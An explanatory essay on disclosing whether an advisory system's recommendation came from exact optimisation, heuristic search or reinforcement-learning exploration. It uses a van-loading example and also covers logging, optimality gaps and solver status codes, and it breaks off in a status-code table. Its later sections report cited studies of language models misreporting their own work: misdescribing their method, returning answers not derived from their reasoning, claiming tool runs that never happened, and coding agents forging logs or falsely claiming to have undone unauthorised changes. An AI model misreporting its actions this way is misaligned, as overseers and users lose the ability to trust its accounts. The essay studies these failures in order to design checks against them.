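# Disclosing the method behind an AI system's recommendation and calibrating reliance on it

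## What a method disclosure says

An advisory system is software that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. Firms use such systems to plan van loads, routes, timetables and production. A method disclosure is a statement to the user about what kind of procedure produced a particular recommendation. It matters because procedures differ in how much they establish about the quality of a recommendation. One may prove that no better option exists, another may stop at an option that looks good, and a system that learns from experience may recommend an option partly to find out how well that option works.

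A van can carry at most 10 kg, and three parcels are waiting: A weighs 6 kg and is worth 36, B weighs 5 kg and is worth 25, and C weighs 5 kg and is worth 24. One program returns A alone, worth 36. Another returns B and C together, worth 49. Both programs label their answer "recommended", so a dispatcher who sees only one of them cannot tell from the screen what kind of answer it is.

With three parcels, the dispatcher could check the answer by hand. There are eight possible loads, counting the empty van. Three are too heavy (A with B, A with C, and all three together), and of the remaining five, B with C is worth the most. With 100 parcels, the number of possible loads has 31 digits, so the dispatcher has to accept the answer on trust.

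### Three kinds of method

Exact optimisation is a procedure that, if it finishes, proves that no allowed solution scores better on the stated objective. The objective is the quantity the system has to maximise or minimise, here the value carried. The proof rarely requires trying every solution. Suppose the program has already found the load B and C, worth 49, and turns to the loads that contain A. Parcel A leaves 4 kg free, which is too little for either of the others, so no load with A can be worth more than 36, and the program can rule out all four such loads at once. Without A, the most the van could carry is B and C, which the program has already found, so the proof is complete.

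*Combining heuristics and Exact Algorithms* (Fakhravar, 2022), a review of both kinds of method, notes that the running time of exact algorithms often rises steeply with the size of the problem, and that much of that time can be spent proving that a solution found early is optimal.

After a finished run, the user can treat the answer as proven, but only for the problem as stated. If the van's real limit is 11 kg, A and B fit together and are worth 61, which is 12 more than the proven answer. In that case the proof is still sound, but somebody entered the wrong limit. This difference between the problem the system solved and the problem the user has is called model mismatch, and using an exact method does not correct it.

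Heuristic search looks for a good solution without proving that it is the best. A simple heuristic for the van takes the parcel with the highest value per kilo, then the next highest that still fits. It takes parcel A first, at 6 per kilo, and stops at a total value of 36 because nothing else fits. A more sophisticated heuristic, local search, starts from some load and keeps making small changes as long as they increase the value. Starting from A, it can remove A (leaving 0) or swap it for B (25) or C (24). All of these changes lower the value, so it also stops at 36. If it starts from C and makes the best available change, it adds B and reaches 49.

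So a heuristic can find the best load, and often does, but it can't prove that the load is the best. Fakhravar notes that local search methods also typically don't give a bound, a proven limit on how good any solution could be. The user can reasonably believe that the load is allowed and that the program made a good attempt, but would need other evidence to know how far the load falls short of the best, if at all.

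A recommendation can often be useful without a proof that it is optimal. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025), a textbook on traffic modelling, argues that for many practical problems, improving a reasonably good solution to the optimal one isn't worth the extra computation, particularly when the heuristic's result is already within the margin of error of the input data. If the parcel values are guesses, a proof based on them adds little. People also settle for good enough solutions. *A History of Metaheuristics* (2017) gives the example of a hunter who insists on calculating the best possible throw at a mammoth and gets the answer after the animal is out of sight.

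Reinforcement learning suits cases where nobody can write the values down in advance, because the system learns the value of actions from the rewards that follow them. In a variation of the van example, the firm finds out what a load earns only after delivery. Forty trips with B and C have averaged 49, and a single trip with A earned 36. B and C is ahead, but one trip is little evidence, and A might usually earn 60. *Learning to Act*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes two useful things a learner can do at this point. It can exploit, by choosing the action with the highest estimated value so far, or explore, by sometimes choosing a different action to improve its estimates.

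If the screen shows A because the system is exploring, the dispatcher can conclude only that the choice may serve learning, not that A has the system's highest estimate. The trial could still turn out well, but if A earns 36 again, today's trip does worse and later trips get most of the benefit. The disclosure has to cover this particular recommendation, because knowing that "this system uses reinforcement learning" doesn't tell the dispatcher whether it is exploring now. The same system may exploit on Monday and explore on Tuesday, and a system that has stopped learning may not explore at all.

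The answer alone doesn't show which method produced it. An answer of parcel A could come from a heuristic that got stuck or from a learner's experiment, and an answer of B and C could come from a proof or from a lucky starting point. Some software already reports part of this missing information, at least to programmers. Google's *Enum Status*, a documentation page for an optimisation service, lists the codes a program can get back with a solution. OPTIMAL means the service has found an optimal solution, and FEASIBLE means it has found an allowed one that is "not necessarily optimal". A method disclosure gives that distinction to the person who has to load the van.

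### What it is easy to confuse with

An explanation gives reasons for the option. The value-per-kilo program's explanation could be that it chose A because A has the highest value per kilo. That is true and easy to follow, but it doesn't reveal that the van could have carried 13 more. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, part of a guidebook for designers of AI products, distinguishes explanations of a specific output (this plant is probably poison oak because of these features) from general explanations of the system, such as what it optimises for. A method disclosure doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it is about a specific output but reports how the system arrived there, not which features favoured the option.

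A method disclosure also requires much less of the user than full transparency would. *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction* (Liu, Marriott and colleagues, 2018) describes modern optimisation software as very complex, often non-deterministic, and working on an internal version of the problem that even experts struggle to read. A user can understand "the program proved that no allowed load is worth more" without following all of that.

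A confidence score usually estimates how likely a prediction is to be right. A program might be 95% confident that parcel A will fetch 36, even though A alone is a worse load than B and C. Likewise, a proof that B and C are the best load on the stated values doesn't make it certain that the trip will earn 49, because a customer may refuse a parcel at the door. Learning systems add a selection probability, which is the chance that the system's rule would have picked this option in this situation. Readers may mistake it for the chance that the option is good.

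Statements about data describe what went into the recommendation. Google PAIR gives the example of a running app that warns, after six in the evening, that its route recommendations don't include street-light data. This warning is arguably more valuable on a dark evening than anything about search procedures, because it shows the runner where to apply their own judgement. But it describes the problem the system solved rather than its method, since an exact solver and a crude rule of thumb could both lack street-light data.

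An online game in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference between disclosing a system's objective and disclosing its method. Players drilled 25 cells on a 32-by-32 map and scored the oil in each cell minus an environmental cost for drilling in forest. In some versions, the researchers told players that the advisory system considered only oil yield and ignored the environmental cost. This notice described the system's objective but not its method. In its most accurate form, the system estimated the hidden oil from 20 random test drills and then recommended a random cell from among those with predicted revenue in the top 20%. A player could understand the notice and still not know that the recommended cell was chosen at random from that group.

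The label "AI" is the least informative, since it fits every method described so far. Liu and colleagues count optimisation as an often overlooked field of AI, so the label can cover both a proof and a guess. Research on trust is similarly vague about methods. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 publications that tried to bring people's trust into line with what a system could do. They had difficulty finding out what powered the systems, because many authors described them only as automated. Much of that literature is therefore unhelpful for learning how people treat a proven answer as opposed to a good try.

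### Trust, reliance and calibration

The usual vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is behaviour, in this case how far the user acts on the recommendation. Trust guides reliance but doesn't determine it. A dispatcher who trusts the program may load the van without it because there is no time to start the program. Another who doubts the program may follow its recommendation anyway because there are six other vans to see to.

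Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's actual capabilities. Overtrust leads to misuse. They cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene after a navigation system malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust". For someone deciding whether to load the van as advised, the goal is calibrated reliance, which rises and falls with the quality of the recommendations.

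Two of their terms help explain why a disclosure should attach to each recommendation. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. Suppose the van program proves on Monday that its load is the best possible. On Tuesday it has three times as many parcels, runs out of time and returns the best load it has found. A dispatcher who knows only the program's general reputation will treat both days alike, but one who knows how each run ended has a reason to check Tuesday's load more carefully.

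What does trust rest on? Lee and See name three bases:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including its reliability and its record so far.
- **Process** is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it within that intent.

A method disclosure describes a system's process. Disclosing exploration also bears on purpose, which Lee and See compare to benevolence between people, because a recommendation made partly for the sake of later trips raises the question of whose interests it serves. The dispatcher, though, mostly wants to know about performance, that is, whether this is a good load and how much better it could have been.

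Performance is hard to observe in this setting. A van that leaves with A and earns 36 appears to have done its job, because the takings don't show that 49 was available. Liu and colleagues argue that, in optimisation generally, users who know their field can easily judge which of two solutions is better, at least when the objective is well defined, but find it hard to know whether a single solution is the best possible. Even a long record of successful trips doesn't show whether the loads were the best available, unless someone has worked out what the best loads would have been.

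Process information may offer a way round the difficulty, since Lee and See observe that people can estimate performance from an understanding of the underlying process. How well this works depends heavily on the method. The dispatcher can conclude from "exact optimisation, run finished" that no load scores higher on the stated figures. The dispatcher can infer almost nothing from "heuristic search" about the size of the shortfall, which could be zero or could be 13 out of 49 (about 27%), as it was with the value-per-kilo rule. "Exploration" is vaguer still, because the system recommended the option partly to find out how good it is.

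Even an accurate disclosure can mislead users if they assume that a method works well because they understand it. According to Lee and See, people tend to trust automation when they can understand its algorithms and those algorithms seem capable of achieving their goals. Any dispatcher can understand the value-per-kilo method, and it seems sensible, but it produces a worse load than the exact solver that finds 49. Perhaps no one in the depot understands that solver. Lee and See do recognize a trade-off, since a simpler, less capable system that people rely on appropriately may sometimes serve them better than a more capable one they can't understand.

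Wischnewski and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey of 96 publications. Performance-oriented calibration tells people about a system's capabilities and limits, while process-oriented calibration explains how the system works and leaves users to infer how well it performs. The researchers expect some users to benefit more than others from process information because users differ in literacy and experience. A dispatcher who has never heard the word "heuristic" may think it means the system is flawed, or that it is sophisticated.

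A method disclosure describes how an AI system produces a recommendation, but users need to judge how well the system performs. Does the disclosure still lead them to rely more on sound recommendations and less on unsound ones, and what else must they know for it to do so?

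## Establishing which method actually produced the output

A false disclosure can do more harm than no disclosure, because a dispatcher who reads "proven best" has a reason to stop checking. The correct label is often hard to establish. For example, a planning program may remove some parcels with a rule of thumb, pass the rest to an exact solver, run out of time and fall back on yesterday's load. The product's brochure may call the whole process "optimisation", though the word fits only the exact solver step.

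### Four mixed pipelines

Exact solvers often work under a time limit, and they usually compute a bound along the way. For the van, a quick bound comes from assuming that the dispatcher can cut parcels into pieces. The best load is then all of A and four-fifths of B, worth 56, so no load of whole parcels can be worth more. If the solver has this bound and has found B and C, worth 49, when the time runs out, it hasn't yet ruled out a load worth 50 or 55. The method is exact, but the run didn't finish, so "exact optimisation" would overstate the result. The accurate label is "best load found before the time limit". B and C is in fact the best load, but the run hadn't proved it.

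Engineers can also give an exact solver a heuristic solution to start from, since a good early solution lets the solver discard weaker alternatives sooner. If the value-per-kilo rule supplies parcel A, worth 36, and the solver then finds B and C and completes the proof, the correct label is "exact optimisation, run finished", because the proof covers every allowed load. If time runs out before the solver improves on A, the recommendation is the heuristic's own answer and should be labelled "heuristic search", perhaps with a bound from the solver, even if the solver printed the result.

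A heuristic does much more damage if it shortens the list of parcels before the solver runs. Suppose the rule drops C, which has the lowest value per kilo, to reduce computation. The remaining parcels, A and B, are too heavy to travel together, so the solver correctly proves that A is the best load left and returns the status OPTIMAL. The dispatcher gets a load worth 36 when one worth 49 was available. It would be accurate to describe this result as the "best load from a shortlist chosen by a rule of thumb", with the shortlist as the weak point.

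Other systems combine search with a learned policy, a rule for choosing actions that the system builds from past rewards. In one common arrangement, the learned part estimates what each load will earn, and the search looks for the load with the highest estimate. With three parcels, the search can check every load and prove which estimate is highest. But if the estimate for A rests on a single trip, it is little more than a guess, and the proof doesn't show which load will actually earn the most. The accurate label is "search guided by learned estimates", because the claim that a load is best depends on how accurate the estimates are.

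If a learned component only decides which loads an exact solver examines first, a finished run still proves that its answer is optimal, because a bad order only slows the solver. On days when a final step replaces the search's choice with a trial, the label is "exploration", however thorough the search was.

Finally, a language model can translate a dispatcher's plain-English message into a problem that the solver accepts, then call the solver. Suppose the message says that the van takes 10 kg and that a 1 kg toolbox is already in the back. The real limit is 9 kg, so B and C together are too heavy and the best load is A. If the language model writes down 10 kg, the solver will prove that B and C together are the best load, which is another case of model mismatch. The proof applies only to the problem as written, so an accurate label would be "exact optimisation of a problem that a language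 model wrote down".

Good evidence shows that this step can fail even when everything after it works. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 436 textbook problems and required each answer to come from a program that the model wrote and an interpreter ran. The best configuration, GPT-5.5 with its reasoning mode on, got 97.6% right. The researchers then changed one condition in some of the problems so that the usual formula no longer applied. In the clearest case, seven of nine model configurations returned exactly the wrong number that the researchers had predicted from the usual formula, and running the code didn't prevent the error because the code calculated that formula correctly.

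Stronger models fell for these traps much less often, with failure rates ranging from 36% down to 3% on traps built from problems that a model could otherwise solve. Even so, the toolbox is the same kind of case, an unusual condition in an otherwise familiar problem.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how often such an error leads to a wrong final answer. Using simulated tools, such as a calendar and a weather service, the experiment changed one detail in the model's first tool call to a wrong but valid value, for example Manchester instead of London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the pairs where all of the altered run's calls executed without errors, it rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The models tested are old (they included GPT-4.1-mini and o3-mini), so newer ones may catch more of these errors.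 But a valid request that names the wrong city, or the wrong van to fill, still triggers no error message.

### The weakest step

In all of these cases, the claim can be no stronger than the weakest step it depends on. It can be hard to tell which steps those are, but a practical test is to ask whether the claim would still be true if a given step had gone badly. If the heuristic had supplied a terrible starting load, the solver's finished proof would still hold, so the claim doesn't depend on the starting load. If the heuristic had chosen a terrible shortlist, "best load" would be false. A list of the system's components therefore isn't enough to work out the label, because whether a heuristic weakens the claim depends on where it is used.

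A single recommendation also contains several claims, which can depend on different steps. A few lines of code can check that a load fits the van using only the weights and the limit, but showing that the load is the best requires a proof that no other load that fits is better. A system that can't support the second claim can often still support the first.

A claim that a recommendation is proven can include the conditions it depends on. Otherwise, a strict reading of the rule would mean that no software output could ever be called proven, because every recommendation depends on figures that somebody typed in and may have mistyped. "The best load for the weights and values entered" stays true even if one of the weights is wrong, and "the best load from the 65 parcels considered" is true when the solver worked from a shortlist.

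A condition only helps if the user can do something with it. A dispatcher can read "limit 10 kg" and remember the toolbox, but can't do much with "given the learned value estimates" and may overlook it and notice only the word "best". In that case it's better to make the weaker claim and leave "best" out.

### What to log

The label depends on what happened during a particular run, which nobody can reliably reconstruct from the answer. The software that runs the pipeline has to record this as it produces each recommendation.

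| What to log | Why |
|---|---|
| Program and version, for every component | An update to the solver or the language model can change the answer |
| The problem as the solver received it | Reveals a wrong weight limit, or parcels that an earlier step removed |
| Termination status | Separates a finished proof from a run that stopped early or failed |
| Time limit | Shows how long the solver had to finish |
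| Bound | Limits how much better any other load could be |
| Random seed | Lets an engineer repeat the program's random choices |
| Fallbacks taken | Identifies the step that really supplied the answer |
| Selection probability, and whether the system was exploring | Separates a trial from the system's current best guess |

Two runs with the same seed can end with different loads if the solver has a time limit, because a solver that stops after 60 seconds does less work on a busy computer than on an idle one. Anyone who needs to reproduce a result exactly should also record how much work the solver did, or limit the work instead of the time.

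Selection probability needs a companion field too, recording whether the program chose the load by its estimate or at random. The program has this information when it makes the choice. Suppose a learning system sends the load with the highest estimate on 90% of days and picks at random on the other 10% from the four loads it could send: A, B, C, or B with C. If B with C has the highest estimate, its selection probability is 92.5%, because it can also be picked at random, and A's is 2.5%. A record of 92.5% makes it very likely that the system chose B with C for its estimate that day, but it could have picked it at random.

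The log must also record what ran, which may differ from what the operator requested. Dai and Fan (2026) met this problem in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, which tested how far language models can count. They tried to compare 90 models with reasoning mode on and off. In eight cases, the provider ignored the request to turn reasoning off, and in five more the model did no reasoning under either setting. In addition, 33 models ignored the temperature setting, which controls how random the output is, and several rejected the seed. A log that copied the settings from the request would have been wrong in all of these cases.

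Here is a made-up record for a larger van on a day when the solver didn't finish:

```
recommendation          1 December 2026, 06:40, van 3
problem                 90 parcels, limit 900 kg, none removed
program                 van planner 4.2, solver 11.0
starting load           value-per-kilo rule, worth 2,120
termination status      time limit reached, allowed load found
time limit              60 seconds
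value of load           2,380
bound                   2,450
random seed             1841
fallbacks taken         none
exploring               no
selection probability   not applicable
```

The dispatcher doesn't need to see any of that. A fixed template can turn it into two sentences: "This load is worth 2,380 on the figures entered. The program ran out of time before it could prove that this is the best load, but no allowed load is worth more than 2,450." If the solver had crashed and the software had fallen back on the value-per-kilo rule, the template would instead produce: "The planning program failed. A simple rule chose this load, and a better one may exist."

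For some firms, the record may also have a legal use. In 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), the firm responsible must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The ruling doesn't appear to require a firm to name the type of algorithm. The passage of the judgment quoted by datenschutz-notizen, a German data-protection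 blog, ties the procedure to the use of "the personal data concerning that person", and a firm could arguably explain that use without saying whether the algorithm was exact or heuristic. But "actually applied" does seem to rule out describing the usual model when a fallback produced the score. The right to this explanation covers automated decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to a van load.

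### Asking the language model instead

When a language model is part of the pipeline and someone asks it how it reached the answer, its reply may clearly describe a method it didn't use.

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave an early demonstration that a model can answer correctly but misdescribe its method. Researchers traced part of what happens inside a model when it adds 36 and 59, and found parallel paths, one producing a rough estimate of the sum and another working out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic tentatively suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum.

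On a harder problem, the cosine of a large number, the model's output sometimes included a claim to have run a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it. This is weaker evidence than the addition result because the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation and could have missed the calculation.

Dai and Fan's counting test gives reason to doubt written reasoning too, although such reasoning looks more promising because the model produces it before the final answer. The models had to count long rows of identical symbols. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning traces that ended in failure, and in 434 of them (62%), the returned number could not have come from the visible reasoning. In some traces, the model gave a number before any counting had begun and then wrote checks that agreed with it. In others, it described a careful method but showed no work.

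Correct answers had a similar problem. Dai and Fan examined 80 correct answers for rows longer than the model could usually count, and 30 included no completed count. One model stopped its tally at 93 and then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was right. Counting identical symbols is an artificial task, and some providers display only a summary of the reasoning, so the 62% shouldn't be applied to van loads. Still, the study covered many current models, and those traces would have misled a reader about where the number came from.

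*Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) tests whether models' answers depend on their written reasoning. The researchers let small open models write out their reasoning, then overwrote the models' internal states at the positions of that text with states from a run without any reasoning. If the answer depends on the reasoning, this should make the reference answer less likely than the same change at random positions does. They measured no extra effect in any layer of Qwen3-4B. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, which its developers had trained for reasoning, showed a larger effect than phi-4, a model nearly four times its size. Finding no extra effect doesn't prove that a model ignored its reasoning, because the information may have moved to other positions in an earlier layer. But it does mean that fluent reasoning isn't enough evidence to assume the answer depends on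 it.

A strong model can also name one method while using another. One of Ran and colleagues' problems, about pollution spreading on an overcast night, specified Turner's coefficients. GPT-5.5 with reasoning claimed to have used them but calculated with Briggs's instead. For a dispatcher, the equivalent would be a program that uses a limit of 10 kg under a note that gives the limit as 9 kg. Ran and colleagues could catch the mismatch because they had the program as well as the note.

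All of this evidence concerns how a model reached an answer it has already given, which is a separate matter from predicting what a model will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. They then compared the predictions with what the models did.

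When the models were given only a description of the situation, the correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28, so they seem to have been drawing on general knowledge about AI assistants. Self-reports from frontier models such as Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were no more accurate than those from smaller ones. Models also gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general.

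Depending on its wording, a disclosure can be a claim about method or a prediction about the model's behavior. "I checked this load with the solver" is a claim about method. "I always check loads with the solver" and "I would tell you if the solver failed" are predictions, and Blandfort and Pawar's results give no reason to believe such predictions just because they come from the model they describe.

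"I'm fairly sure about this load" is different again, since it describes the model's own state. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such reports by having six open models name words from their definitions. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at separating the words they could name from the words they couldn't, but measurements computed from the models did separate them. The paper recommends measuring a model rather than asking it. The same advice seems sensible for advisory systems, although a vocabulary test is quite different from a loading plan.

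### Claims to have run a program

Often the most important claim in a disclosure is that a solver ran. Language models sometimes output this claim when no solver has run. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes conversations in which an assistant presented invented output as the result of running code. Users challenged some of these false claims and let others pass. More often, the assistant answered a short calculation without indicating whether a program had run. Some users typed in trivial sums, perhaps to see how the assistant worked, but a model can get those right without a program, so a correct answer told them very little about whether one had run.

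In Gurram's experiments with 13 models, the share of runs in which a model reported a tool's result without having called any tool ranged from 0% to 42.5%. Those rates are lower bounds, and the software around the models was partly responsible. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs in which no tool ran, the model wrote its tool request and its final answer in a single response, and the software accepted the answer without executing the request. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with a standard interface. A firm that finds invented results in its own system should therefore check the software that connects the model to its tools before it changes the model.

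Newer and larger models seem to invent whole runs less often. Ran and colleagues confirmed ten cases of fabricated execution, eight from ClimateGPT models and two from Qwen-3.6-27B, and found none in frontier models. But they scanned only the wording of the responses, so they could have missed a well-written fabrication.

Coding agents, which can act on a user's files and systems, have misreported their actions in more serious ways. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies 86 incidents as unsupported claims to have done something, such as an agent that repeatedly claimed to have reversed an unauthorised change when it hadn't. Another 53 involved forged evidence, including fake terminal logs. A disclosure therefore can't rely on a log that the language model writes about itself. The record has to come from the software that executes the model's tool calls, and the model shouldn't be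 able to edit it.

That software also affects how honest the model's own report is. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, forced models to call a tool that returned nothing usable. None of the responses were dishonest when the tool returned the status "error", but up to 45.3% were when it returned "ok" with a corrupted, outdated or empty value. This suggests that if the van planner's solver times out without finding any load, it should send the language model an explicit failure rather than a blank plan marked "ok".

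Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because every sentence in the report can be true. But an unreported problem can change how a recommendation should be labeled. Suppose today's price file is missing and the language model uses last week's prices. It calls the solver, which finishes, and the model reports that the load is proven optimal. The dispatcher has no reason to suspect that the proof is based on last week's prices. A log with a field for fallbacks would reveal the substitution if the software that reads the price file fills in that field.

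### When a model's word is enough

A language model's explanation is good enough when the user can check it immediately. For example, the model can restate the problem it wrote down ("limit 10 kg, three parcels"), and a dispatcher who mentioned the toolbox will see that the limit is wrong. The model can also explain what a bound is, and it can put the log record into friendlier language as long as software checks the status and figures against the record before the user sees them.

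The log is the place to check whether the solver ran and finished, which version it was, what bound it reached, and whether a fallback or an exploratory choice supplied the answer. This check is needed even when the model's statement sounds like an admission. Some of the dishonest responses that Sethi and colleagues counted were refusals in which the model blamed a policy or a technical limit that didn't exist. A statement like "I wasn't able to run the solver" is therefore a good reason to check the log, but it can't replace that check.

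Sometimes the log will show that the language model produced the load by itself, without a solver. In that case, nobody can currently give the dispatcher a dependable account of the method, and the model's written reasoning isn't a dependable substitute. The disclosure should be something like "A language model suggested this load without running a planning program." The dispatcher can still add up the weights to see whether the load fits, but would need to run a solver to find out whether a better one exists.

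## Reporting results of exact optimisation and heuristic search

A planning program usually records the value of the load it found, a bound on the best possible value, and the reason it stopped. The dispatcher can learn much more from a disclosure of these than from the word "optimised" or "heuristic". The small van example shows where each figure comes from. The van carries at most 10 kg, and the parcels are A (6 kg, worth 36), B (5 kg, worth 25) and C (5 kg, worth 24).

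### How a bound becomes a proof

The program calculates the bound of 56 as if the parcels could be cut. It fills the van in descending order of value per kilo (6 for A, 5 for B, 4.8 for C) and cuts the last parcel to fit, which gives 36 for A plus 20 for four-fifths of B.

An exact solver can lower the bound with branch and bound, which splits the possible loads into groups and calculates a bound for each. B was the parcel that needed cutting, so the solver separates loads with B from loads without it. A load with B has 5 kg left, enough for five-sixths of A, which gives 25 + 30 = 55. A load without B can hold all of A and four-fifths of C, which gives 36 + 19.2 = 55.2. Every load belongs to one of these groups, so the overall bound is now the larger of the two, 55.2.

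The solver keeps splitting until no group could contain anything better than the best load found. Here is the whole run, starting with A already in hand from the value-per-kilo rule:

| Split | Bounds of the new groups | Best load found | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | All loads: 56 | A, worth 36 | 56 |
| All loads, by B | With B: 55. Without B: 55.2 | A, worth 36 | 55.2 |
| Loads without B, by C | With C: 54. Without C: 36 | A, worth 36 | 55 |
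| Loads with B, by A | With A: too heavy. Without A: 49 | B and C, worth 49 | 54 |
| Loads with C but not B, by A | With A: too heavy. Without A: 24 | B and C, worth 49 | 49 |

In the last row, the bound equals the value of the load, which proves that no better load exists. But the solver had found B and C one step earlier, when the bound still allowed a load worth 54. This also happens on large problems. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a help page from the maker of a commercial solver, describes runs that find the best solution while the bound is still 40% away and spend the remaining time proving that it is the best. So a dispatcher who reads that a load "could be up to 10% better" shouldn't conclude that a better one exists.

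Many runs stop before that last row. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) reports tests of the new version of SCIP, an open-source solver, on problems that earlier versions could solve. With a 90-minute limit, 888 of 1,046 runs (about 85%) finished. A planner that has 60 seconds before the van leaves will often have to report an unfinished run.

It would be wrong, though, to tell the user that an exact answer was impossible or that finding one must take exponential time. Many planning problems have no known fast general method, but nobody has shown that such a method can't exist, because P versus NP is still open. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve.

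The number of possible loads is also a poor guide to difficulty. With 100 parcels, that number has 31 digits, but a program can find the best load by filling in a table of about 50,000 entries if the weights are whole kilos and the limit is 500 kg. Extra rules about routes and delivery times can rule out this shortcut. The statement "The program ran out of time after 60 seconds" is accurate however hard the problem is.

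### What can be said about an answer of 36

Suppose the screen shows parcel A, worth 36, and the dispatcher knows only that a heuristic chose it. The dispatcher can't tell from this how good the choice is, because the value-per-kilo rule can do very badly. Given a 1 kg parcel worth 7 and a 10 kg parcel worth 60, the rule would select the small one first, because it is worth 7 per kilo and the large one only 6. The large one would then no longer fit, and the van would carry a value of 7 instead of 60.

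A small change to the rule prevents this. The program compares the rule's load with the most valuable single parcel and sends whichever is worth more. If every parcel would fit in the van by itself, the load it sends is always worth at least half as much as the best possible load.

For the proof, we load parcels in order of value per kilo until one doesn't fit. The loaded parcels plus the one that didn't fit are worth at least as much as the cut-parcel bound, since the cut load contains only part of that last parcel. The best real load can't be worth more than that bound. So the loaded parcels and the one left behind are together worth at least as much as the best load, and the more valuable of the two must be worth at least half of it. In the van, A is worth 36 and B, the parcel that didn't fit, is worth 25, which makes 61 in total and is above 56.

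A proof like this is an approximation guarantee. It holds for every set of parcels, so the firm knows it before anyone runs the program. A bound calculated for today's parcels usually narrows things further:

| What the dispatcher knows | What follows for a load worth 36 |
|---|---|
| A heuristic chose it | Nothing about its quality |
| The heuristic guarantees at least half of the best | The best load is worth at most 72 |
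| The bound is 56 | The load is worth at least 64% of the best (36/56) |
| The best load is worth 49 | The load is worth 73% of the best (36/49) |

The 50% and 64% are minimums, but a reader could easily mistake them for estimates. "At least half as good as the best" sounds like a poor load, even though the method may usually come very close to the best. "No allowed load is worth more than 56" is harder to misread, and the dispatcher can compare it with the 36 on the screen.

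A guarantee also depends on the exact problem. If the firm forbids certain parcels from travelling together, the proof above no longer works, because the load the rule picks may break the new condition. Whoever maintains the disclosure then has to remove the guarantee. The cut-parcel bound still holds, since the new condition can only reduce what the van may carry.

Calculating that bound takes hardly any longer than running the heuristic. So although heuristics often come without a bound, a firm can sometimes add one with little extra computation and tell the dispatcher far more. Useful bounds are much harder to get for some other problems, such as planning long routes.

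### The optimality gap

The optimality gap is the difference between the current solution's value and the bound. For parcel A and a bound of 56, the gap is 20. Software usually reports the gap as a percentage, which depends on the denominator used.

Gurobi divides by the value of the solution, which gives 20/36, or 56%. FICO's Xpress solver, according to its documentation page *MIPRELSTOP*, divides by the larger of the solution and the bound, which gives 20/56, or 36%. Both figures are correct. The first means that the best load could be worth up to 56% more than this one, and the second means that this load falls at most 36% short of the best. The true shortfall is 27% (13/49), which neither solver could report without finishing the proof.

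Suppose instead that the objective is to minimise the length of a route, and that the route found is 110 km long and the bound is 100 km. Gurobi and Xpress now both give a gap of 10/110, or 9%. Infor's *OPT_MIPRELSTOP*, an undated manual page for scheduling software, gives a formula that divides by the bound, so the gap is 10%.

The percentage can also change when the load does not. Google's documentation for its free solver, CP-SAT, warns that the solver's relative gap depends on any fixed amount in the objective. If the firm adds a contract fee of 1,000 to the value of every trip, A's gap falls from 56% to 1.9% (20/1,036), though the van carries the same parcel and could still gain the same 20.

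Subtracting a fixed amount can even make the gap rise when the solution improves. Suppose each trip costs 50 and has to run anyway, so A brings in −14, B and C bring in −1, and the bound is 6. When the solver replaces A with the better load, the gap under Gurobi's formula rises from 143% to 700%. Gurobi notes that the relative gap can rise like this when the solution and the bound have opposite signs.

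It's therefore better to give a dispatcher the two amounts: "This load is worth 36, and no allowed load is worth more than 56." If the screen has to show a percentage, the sentence should make clear what it is a percentage of.

### What a solver means by "optimal"

Solvers report how a run ended with a status code. The table matches the main codes in Gurobi's *Optimization Status Codes* and Google's *CP-SAT Solver* to statements that a dispatcher could use:

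| How the run ended | Gurobi | CP-SAT | What to tell the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished, within the tolerance | OPTIMAL | OPTIMAL | "On the figures entered, no allowed load is worth more than this one." |
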